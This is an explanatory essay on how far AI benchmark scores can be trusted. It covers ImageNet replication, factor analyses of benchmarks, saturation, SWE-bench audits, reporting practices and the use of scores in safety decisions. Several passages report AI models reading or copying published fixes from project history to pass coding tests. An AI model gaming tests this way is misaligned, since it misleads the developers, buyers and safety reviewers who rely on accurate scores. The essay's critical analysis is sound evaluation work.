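Information was lost in both directions. The models had the doctors' full description when they worked alone, but only what the participant typed when they were in conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and participants then often failed to pick it out, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were right. The models were also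 inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues tested whether an exam would have predicted these problems by giving the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer. Exam scores and people's results were largely uncorrelated across models and scenarios. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each of the ten scenarios had only about 24 questions, and a score of 80% on 24 questions has a margin of error of 16 points. That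 much noise would hide a moderate correlation, but it can't explain why the exam scores were so much higher than people's results.

When a language model played the patients in place of the human participants, the simulated patients got better results than real people did. Their results also only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more carefully or ask more questions. The three models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, although an exam score wouldn't measure that either.

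MMLU's medical subjects have the same limitation as MedQA, because each question already contains the relevant facts in medical language. A score of 90% in professional medicine is therefore decent evidence that a model can recognise a diagnosis once someone has gathered and written up the case, but very weak evidence that a parent who types two sentences into a chatbot will learn whether to call an ambulance.

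Giving the model to trained staff may not close the gap. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with access to a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. A hospital considering such a tool needs results from the people who will use it, whether patients or doctors.

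## Checking whether rankings and trends hold up

A score can overstate how useful a model is and still show correctly that it is better than a rival or last year's version. Often that is all a reader needs. A firm choosing between two models, for example, doesn't have to know exactly how many bugs each will fix. The best evidence that benchmarks can support such comparisons comes from ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed through the 2010s.

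### A new test and the old ranking

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test of 10,000 pictures. They took the pictures from the same photo site and a similar period as the originals, and had Mechanical Turk workers check them in the same way. They ran more than 60 models on both tests. The top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order barely changed. The model in first place dropped to third, and the one in fourth, which had been only 0.4 points behind it on the old test, rose to first.

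The later models lost slightly less than the earlier ones, which is evidence that years of tuning to the old pictures did not cause the drop. If tuning had caused it, the later models should have lost the most, because their developers had more scores to learn from. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and to about 1.7 points when the team repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures.

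The more likely cause is that the new pictures were harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new test, all with correct labels, which differed in how readily workers recognised the object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the old test on the hardest version and 2.1 points above it on the easiest. They had tried to match the hardest version to the original, but many pictures had been judged by only about ten workers, so some qualified by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues measured the pictures again in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) and corrected for this, which left only 3.6 points of their initial 11.7-point drop unexplained.

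Recht and colleagues also give a simple model in which a harder test lowers every score but keeps the order. Each model has one skill level *s*, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Accuracy is then

Φ((*s* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + 1)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With *σ* = 1 and *μ* = 0, models with skills of 0.5 and 1.3 score 64% and 82%. If *μ* rises to 0.5, they score 50% and 71%. The weaker model loses more, much as AlexNet did, though neither model had adapted to the test.

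### Why reuse did so little harm

Statisticians had good reason to worry about reusing a test. Suppose a developer has 1,000 programs that guess at random on 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The developer looks up each program's score, reverses the answers of those below 50%, and takes a majority vote of all 1,000 on every question. The vote will score about 60% on this test but about 50% on any other.

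Nobody builds picture classifiers this way. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly used the test to check whether a new model beat the previous best, which reveals far less about the answers than 1,000 separate scores do. The models were also alike, because they were all trained with similar methods on the same pictures. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that ImageNet models agree with each other far more than their accuracy alone would imply. When two models get nearly the same pictures right and wrong, there are few pictures on which luck could put one ahead of the other.

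The stable ImageNet ranking doesn't rule out overfitting, because reusing the test set could have raised every model's old score by the same amount. Kaggle, a website for data competitions, allows a cleaner check. It ranks entrants publicly on one test set during a contest, then decides the winner on another that it uses only once. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in more than 100 contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

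In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* and an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt (2025) accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks, including the one from Goodhart's law, but argues that benchmarks reliably rank models, even though accuracy figures seldom carry over even between similar datasets. One of his examples is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

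### What language models change

The ImageNet competitors all trained on the same data, so the ranking compared their methods. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so a leaderboard ranks the finished models rather than the methods alone. A weaker model may come first because its developer trained it on more material like the test, or on the test itself. For example, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from first of four to last when researchers counted its answers to memorised items as wrong. Hardt therefore doesn't extend his defence to ordinary language-model leaderboards, and recommends giving every model the same practice before the test.

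Zhang and colleagues did this with 61 models and found that rankings disagreed even between benchmarks for the same skill. Two maths benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 78% of the time before the practice and 92% after it.

Hardt also worries about leaderboards that combine many tests, because the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by the share of head-to-head comparisons they win over three tests. Model A beats model B on two tests, and B beats A on the third, so A leads. The leaderboard then adds two weaker models, which lose to both A and B on the first two tests but score between them on the third. A now wins six of its nine comparisons and B wins seven, so B leads, though neither model has changed. Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but the ranking then depends on how the scores are scaled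 and weighted.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

Despite these disagreements, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Statisticians describe this pattern with a common factor, a single number for each model that explains as much as possible of its results across all the tests.

The simplest case has two benchmarks, with each score expressed in standard deviations from that benchmark's mean. A model's common score is the average of the two, so a model with 1.5 on a knowledge test and 0.9 on a coding test has a common score of 1.2. It is 0.3 above that on the knowledge test and 0.3 below it on the coding test. If the two benchmarks correlate at *r* across all models, the common score accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation in scores. That is 90% when *r* is 0.8 but still 50% when the benchmarks are uncorrelated, so the percentage means little without the number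 of tests.

The correlation also depends on which models are compared, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly across all models but only weakly among the top five. Suppose shared ability accounts for 0.8 of the variance on each benchmark and factors specific to that benchmark account for the other 0.2, which gives a correlation of 0.8. If ability is spread half as widely among leading models, its variance falls to a quarter of 0.8, or 0.2, and the correlation falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), or 0.5. If ability is spread a quarter as widely, the correlation is only 0.2.

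Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It warns that tests covering many years of models tend to correlate more strongly, since a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test.

Epoch AI uses this agreement to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the formula that Paquin and Jain used for single MMLU questions to whole benchmarks. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A program estimates all of these together. It uses models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one to estimate how much harder the new one is, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude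 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the research paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

The models' order doesn't seem to depend much on Epoch AI's choice of tests. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version of the formula to a different collection of agent benchmarks, and its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's. This is good evidence for the broad order, but much weaker evidence for the order of models next to each other at the top, for the reason given above.

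### Ability, size or tuning?

A common factor could reflect a general ability, but it could also reflect model size or some developers' habit of tuning for every popular benchmark at once.

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, that the factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning puzzles. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the explained variance. Parameter count accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then added size to the analysis and modelled the relationship between ability and score as an S-curve instead of a straight line. This produced three main factors instead of one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance.

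But size had little to do with that split. With the S-curve but without size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns also hid one task at a time and tried to predict the top fifth of the scores on it. On all 19 tasks, size alone predicted those scores less accurately than either of two methods that used the models' other scores. Benchmark results therefore carry information about a model that its size doesn't. Kearns's own method had a lower average error than the older one (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference isn't statistically significant, and a single task accounts for about 70% of it.

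A factor that follows model size can also reflect ability. Developers make models larger because larger ones usually learn more. The link to size is a problem for someone who wants to explain how models work, but much less of one for a buyer, as long as higher-scoring models also do better work.

Shared tuning would be more damaging, but the experiment by Zhang and colleagues is evidence against it. If the common factor came from some developers preparing for all the tests and others for none, equal practice should have weakened it. Instead, its share of the variance across 24 benchmarks grew from 70% to 86%, because uneven preparation had been making the scores less consistent. The factor also rose with the computing power used in training.

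Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models and wasn't a test they could prepare for. Among base models, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice (Kendall's tau = 0.78). So for open models of up to 14 billion parameters, the factor probably reflects something real that grows with scale.

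Nobody has run this experiment on the leading closed models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for their scores. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability drives results on all tasks, so a model that improves on 40 benchmarks will probably do well on an unusual 41st. In the "contingent" explanation, developers have to work on each skill separately and happen to improve many at once, so the model could do badly on the 41st.

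The analysis slightly supports the contingent explanation. One component captures about half the variance in the index's data. Models that score high on the next component, which is only borderline significant, are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The five highest are all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's well-known focus on coding agents. If the contingent explanation is right, the firm that wants contract review could learn very little from a model's high place on the index, unless some developer had worked on contracts.

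### The reordering of June 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a Coding Agent Index that averages three benchmarks with equal weight. In June 2026 it replaced one of them, a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro, with DeepSWE because some models had been copying fixes from the project history. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points. It passed Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, at 73, and was one point behind Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.

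Copying explains only part of this. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which made DeepSWE, had caught Claude models reading the fixes in SWE-bench Pro, so removing that test would lower their scores. But copying can't explain why GPT-5.5 gained 11 points. The average has three equal parts, so the model must have scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than the 31 it got on the SWE-bench Pro items. Those items may have been harder, or their tests may have rejected more correct patches. Either way, one model's scores on two benchmarks for the same skill differed enough to change the order at the top.

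The new order is also uncertain. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so a score of 64% has a margin of error of about nine points. That margin amounts to three points on the index, which is as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Replacing the tests also makes it harder to compare scores over time. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions of the index between May and November 2026. In October, FrontierCode, which grades whether a maintainer would merge the change, replaced DeepSWE. Terminal-Bench has gone from version 2.0 to 4.1, and the third test has new grading rules. An agent that scored 70 in May and one that scored 75 in November were therefore tested differently. To compare them, a reader would need both agents' results on the same version, or at least several other agents' results on both versions.

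### Steady progress on an S-curve

Even a fixed test can mislead readers about the speed of progress. The table shows the results of Epoch AI's formula for two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has one of 0.21.

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
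|---|---|---|
| 125 | 16% | 1% |
| 135 | 30% | 10% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 155 | 68% | 88% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |

Capability rises by ten points in every row, but the ARC-AGI score rises a little, then by about 40 points twice, then a little again. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in the six months before February 2026, and that slowdown isn't evidence that coding ability was improving more slowly. The index's units depend on its formula, so "ten points" isn't a fixed amount of ability either, but the formula does account for the flat ends of the curve.

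Rising scores can also come partly from better preparation for the test, as they did on MMLU. Scores have risen on new tests as well as old ones, so it is much more certain that models are improving than how fast they are improving.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so near its ceiling, on the flat upper end of the curve, that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. In the table, an increase in capability from 165 to 175 would raise the expected ARC-AGI score by less than two points. On a 500-item test, that is about seven items, and a few faulty ones could hide or reverse the difference.

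The same thing happens with single items. In item response theory, the information that an item gives about a model of ability *θ* is

*a*²*P*(1 − *P*),

where *a* is the item's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of getting it right. An item with *a* = 2 and average difficulty gives an information value of 1.0 for an average model. For a model two standard deviations better, *P* is 98% and the value is 0.07. The item was excellent for separating ordinary models and is nearly worthless for separating strong ones.

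A tester without the software can use a simpler measure from school testing, the share of strong models that solve the item minus the share of weak models that do. If 27 of 30 strong models and 12 of 30 weak ones solve it, the difference is 0.5, which is very good. A difference near zero means the item doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. If the weak models do better, the answer key is probably wrong.

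In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) also model leaks and tuning. In their formal model, an item best separates leading models when its difficulty is close to those models' ability, and it loses that power in proportion to how predictable it is to developers or models. They also assume that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer experts can write harder items. If so, each replacement benchmark will cost more than the last. This is an assumption, not a finding, but it fits the trouble test makers have had keeping up.

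One response is to score models only on the items that are still hard. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls an item saturated if the three strongest models all solve it, and estimates ability from the rest. This restores some separation between models, but it biases scores against those three, because at least one of them failed each remaining item, partly by bad luck. It also keeps faulty items, because strong models keep failing them. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found most of the unfair tests by examining problems that strong models kept failing.

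A benchmark can still be too easy after it is repaired. Claude Opus 5 solved nearly every task in the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, so that version can't show whether the next model is better.

Researchers have no agreed rule for when to retire a benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which adjusts the price of AI services for quality, links older and newer models through ten benchmarks and excludes benchmarks that no longer separate recent models. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It is sensible to stop using a benchmark to compare leading models when the gaps between them are smaller than the margin of error on the shared items, or when most of the items they still fail are found to be faulty.

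MMLU and SWE-bench Verified have both passed that point. GPT-4o scored about 88% on MMLU in 2024, so later models could gain only five or six points before reaching the ceiling. The best score on Verified is above the ceiling, so its last few points depend mostly on flawed items and memorized fixes.

Both tests still work for weaker models. Two small models that run on a laptop might score 45% and 65% on MMLU, and that gap reflects a real difference in exam knowledge, provided that neither model trained on the test. A benchmark that can no longer rank the leading models can also still reveal damage, such as when a firm compresses a model to make it cheaper to run and its MMLU score falls from 88% to 79%.

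## Reporting a score so that others can check it

A buyer who reads "80% on SWE-bench Verified" in an announcement can do few of these checks, because most need details that only the tester has. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an essay accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales deck and reorganizes a team around the model. Nobody has told the director that the model may have seen some of the fixes in training, or that some tests required things missing from the task description. Ganhotra proposes that anyone who publishes scores follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail".

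### What to publish with a score

The record published with a score should explain how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, how the tester limited leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If some items are cleaner than the rest, Ganhotra wants both scores reported. The table also includes the claim, the harness and the number of attempts, using the example of an invented model that resolves 400 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified.

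| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can repair most small, clearly described bugs in popular Python projects |
| Item audit | Reviewers judged 82 items unfair (item numbers and reasons attached) |
| Exposure checks | Given only the item number, the model wrote out the fix for 12 items |
| Harness | Version, prompts, tools and time limit; no internet access or later project history |
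| Attempts | One per item; the developer tested five versions and reports the best |
| Error range | 76.5% to 83.5%, from chance alone |
| Second score | 368 of the 418 fair items (88%) and 32 of the 82 unfair ones (39%) |

The last row shows a 39% pass rate on the unfair items, which can't be seen from the headline score. The model may be good at guessing what programmers usually do, or it may have seen the fixes, so the exposure checks are worth examining more closely. The 88% is comparable only with other models' scores on the same 418 items, since removing items that many models fail raises every model's score.

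The most useful attachment is a 500-line file that records which items the model resolved, and it is also one of the easiest to produce. Readers can use it to recalculate the score whenever someone finds another faulty item, and to compare two models item by item.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presents a checklist for people who build tests for agents. Thirteen of its points concern reporting, and none of the ten benchmarks that Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined met them all. SWE-bench Verified met four, because its data and harness are public and its designers explain which ability it measures and whether it tests the model, the agent software or both. It got no credit for preventing contamination or for reporting statistical significance or a human score.

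One of the 13 points is to report the score of a trivial agent. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent that returns empty responses succeeds 38% of the time, while one based on GPT-4o succeeds 35% of the time. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and doing nothing counts as success on those. Only one of the ten benchmarks reported such a baseline. It would add little to SWE-bench, because an empty patch leaves the bug in place and fails. For MMLU, the nearest equivalent is the score of a model given only the answer options.

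A completed checklist can also be wrong, so the evidence behind each point matters more than the total. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified no credit for efforts to find and correct flaws, although 93 developers had screened its items for that purpose. They gave it full credit for keeping the answers from agents, although agents could read later fixes in the project history.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares reporting schemes and classifies BetterBench, an earlier framework for assessing benchmarks, as partly covering a benchmark's documentation but not the records of individual test runs. A benchmark could do well on either list while a developer reports a score on it without naming the harness. Ganhotra's audit trail avoids this because it accompanies each score.

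Official guidance is aimed at the people who run the tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark to suit a stated goal, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. International guidance from July, NAAIMES (2026), still refers readers to that draft for tests of agents and does not cover how to interpret results. NIST has also tested a statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

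### What developers publish now

Current practice is far from these standards. Reuel and colleagues gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum output length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Results for agents need more settings, and all of these results lacked a description of the agent's plan and limits.

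The database had results from both developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries contained none. The database draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so it may lack some settings that a developer published in a long PDF, which could explain part of the difference.

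For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for the error range.

Ganhotra describes how OpenAI and Anthropic handled these issues in 2026 releases. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it marked the SWE-bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". A footnote in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 release said that the company's memorization checks had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Ganhotra considers these disclosures inadequate because both companies knew enough to warn readers but kept promoting the headline scores.

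To correct a score for flawed items, a reader needs the number of flagged items, the rule for flagging them and the score without them. A warning of "some problems" is better than no warning, but it doesn't give the reader enough to make the correction. Removing 20 flagged items from a 500-item benchmark could lower a score of 80% to about 79%, while removing 200 could lower it to about 67%. The headline score is still worth reporting because it lets readers compare the model with earlier ones.

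The same releases included tests that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, the announcement gave no results for other companies' models and no information about the tasks or how OpenAI had checked them. Even the number of tasks would help readers judge the 4.6-point gap, because if the two results were independent, the test would need about 750 tasks for the gap to exceed the margin of error. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test, and Cursor led its Composer 2.5 announcement with scores on its own CursorBench.

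When such details are missing, a reader can do as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) did in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They recorded each benchmark result with the data version and test conditions, and kept only a narrower claim if a source left these out. For example, a reader could treat the Expert-SWE result as OpenAI's report that GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on some of OpenAI's own coding tasks, and leave out the 73.1%.

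### Public or private test items

Keeping a test private makes a model less likely to have trained on it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the items for faults. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro covered the 731 public items but not the 1,134 that Scale Labs holds back. Scale Labs uses the same process to build tasks from public and private code, so a similar share of the hidden items may be broken.

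Private items also require readers to trust both whoever holds them and the developers of the closed models being tested. The holder may have a commercial interest in the results. Snowflake, for instance, makes its own coding agent, and a version that customers can't yet use solved the most tasks on Snowflake's private test. The company discloses this, but readers can't check whether the tasks suit its agent. The developer of a closed model must be trusted too, because anyone who tests the model has to send the questions to the developer's servers.

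One compromise is to publish a random sample of the private items and stop using that sample for scoring. If reviewers find faults in 10 of 100 sampled items, the fault rate in the whole set is probably between about 4% and 16%. That is precise enough to distinguish a sound test from one like SWE-bench Pro, where about 30% of the public items are broken. The drawback is that someone has to replace the 100 published items.

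Under delayed release, the holder keeps all the items secret while they are in use and publishes them afterwards. This lets anyone check the old scores, but by then developers have announced them and buyers have acted on them.

Public test items can carry a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to remove the file from their training data. OpenAI recommends strictly honouring these markers and putting test files behind a password. Both measures take little effort. A canary string can also provide evidence of a leak, because a model that reproduces it was probably trained on the file or a copy. But the marker works only if developers honour it, and it doesn't protect against paraphrases or copies that omit it. It is especially weak for SWE-bench, because the fixes are in the projects' own code, which has no marker.

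Adding fresh items on a schedule, as SWE-rebench does, gives better protection. The main drawback is the work of checking them. The screening for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 reviews to produce 500 items, or about ten per item, so a benchmark that added 50 items a month to the same standard would need about 500 reviews a month. Scores from different months would also be harder to compare. A new test may not stay useful for long, either. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 benchmarks in which 42.9% of those less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

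Privately written tasks with human graders avoid many of these problems. OpenAI cites its own GDPVal, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the work, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

Third-party testers can keep their test items private or repeat a developer's test. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's own agent software. It documented its hardware and fixed several faults in the testing framework. The matching results are good evidence that the published score didn't depend on an undisclosed setting. They can't show that the score was a fair measure of ability, because a rerun on the same items repeats any unfair tests and gives the model the same chance to use memorized fixes.

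Governments have started testing models too. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and it has an agreement to support testing for federal purchases. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a newer programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. It begins with models that handle both images and text, so it won't replace SWE-bench for now. Public testers don't sell models, but they need funding and access. A national agency may also have an interest in how foreign models compare with domestic ones, so it should publish its methods too.

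### When the auditor is a competitor

The audits that did most to discredit SWE-bench Verified and Pro came from OpenAI, which competes on both. The Decoder suggests OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open-source ones. When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it cited a record of 80.9%, the score Anthropic had announced for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI also used its own GPT-5 to probe its rivals' models for memorized fixes.

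There is also evidence against a purely strategic motive. OpenAI helped create Verified, and it reports that it first noticed contamination in its own models. It later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Other groups also found broken items in Pro, although one of them, Datacurve, makes a competing benchmark. Both tests probably have serious faults, as the audits found, but outsiders can't confirm the exact counts.

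OpenAI published examples and totals but no label for each item. Its account of the SWE-bench Pro audit shows why the labels matter. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any of the 286 flagged items, yet they counted only 249 as broken, so some further rule must have excluded the other 37. The engineers also looked at the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have brought their final verdicts closer to it. Outsiders could check both points if OpenAI published every engineer's verdict from before and after that step.

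For many faults, the auditor can publish a patch that others can read and run, so they don't have to take the auditor's word. A patch that fixes the reported bug but fails the test shows that the test is unfair, and a wrong patch that passes shows that it is too lenient. To estimate how many faults the first filter missed, the auditor could have people review a random sample of the 445 items the filter didn't flag. For memorization, OpenAI could publish its judge model's ratings for each of the three models it probed on each of the 500 Verified items. Outsiders could then tell whether OpenAI's examples are typical and whether one company's model has memorized more than another's.

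Publishing every detail of a faulty test item can leak its answer to future models. For example, models trained on a public note that a hidden test requires a function called `get_annotation` would learn that name. But a plain list of the faulty items would reveal almost nothing, and it would be enough for every developer to report a second score that excludes them. MMLU-Redux already provides such labels for MMLU, so anyone can score a model on the sound questions alone or dispute a particular label.

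### Scores in safety decisions

A misleading score can do more harm in a safety decision than in a purchase. OpenAI writes that benchmark results inform its decisions under the Preparedness Framework, and that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release. It also lists tests other than SWE-bench, so one bad score needn't decide the outcome. But if the other tests have similar faults, using several gives less protection than it seems to.

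Suppose a safety team plans to add precautions once a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's audit implies that a model which solved every fair item without copying would score about 76%. However capable that model was, it might never reach the threshold, so the team might not add the precautions and could put a dangerous model into use. A less capable model that copied published fixes could pass 80%, and the team would then waste time and money on precautions it didn't need yet.

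A developer's incentives also depend on the score's purpose, because a high score helps in a launch announcement, while a low score in a safety review makes the model easier to release. A company could advertise the best of several attempts in a strong harness and assess risk with a single attempt in a weak one, and both scores would be accurate. Outsiders can detect this only if the company publishes the harness and the number of attempts with each score.

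Reuel and colleagues found that the developer was the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This matters because tests of how far a model can act by itself, which companies sometimes use to judge risk, are mostly agent benchmarks.

Some of these tests can't be public, because a detailed test of a dangerous skill may help people who want to misuse it. A developer can still publish the claim, the number of items and attempts, and the error range. It can also give the items and transcripts to an outside tester in confidence. The tester should be free to publish its conclusion even if the developer disagrees.
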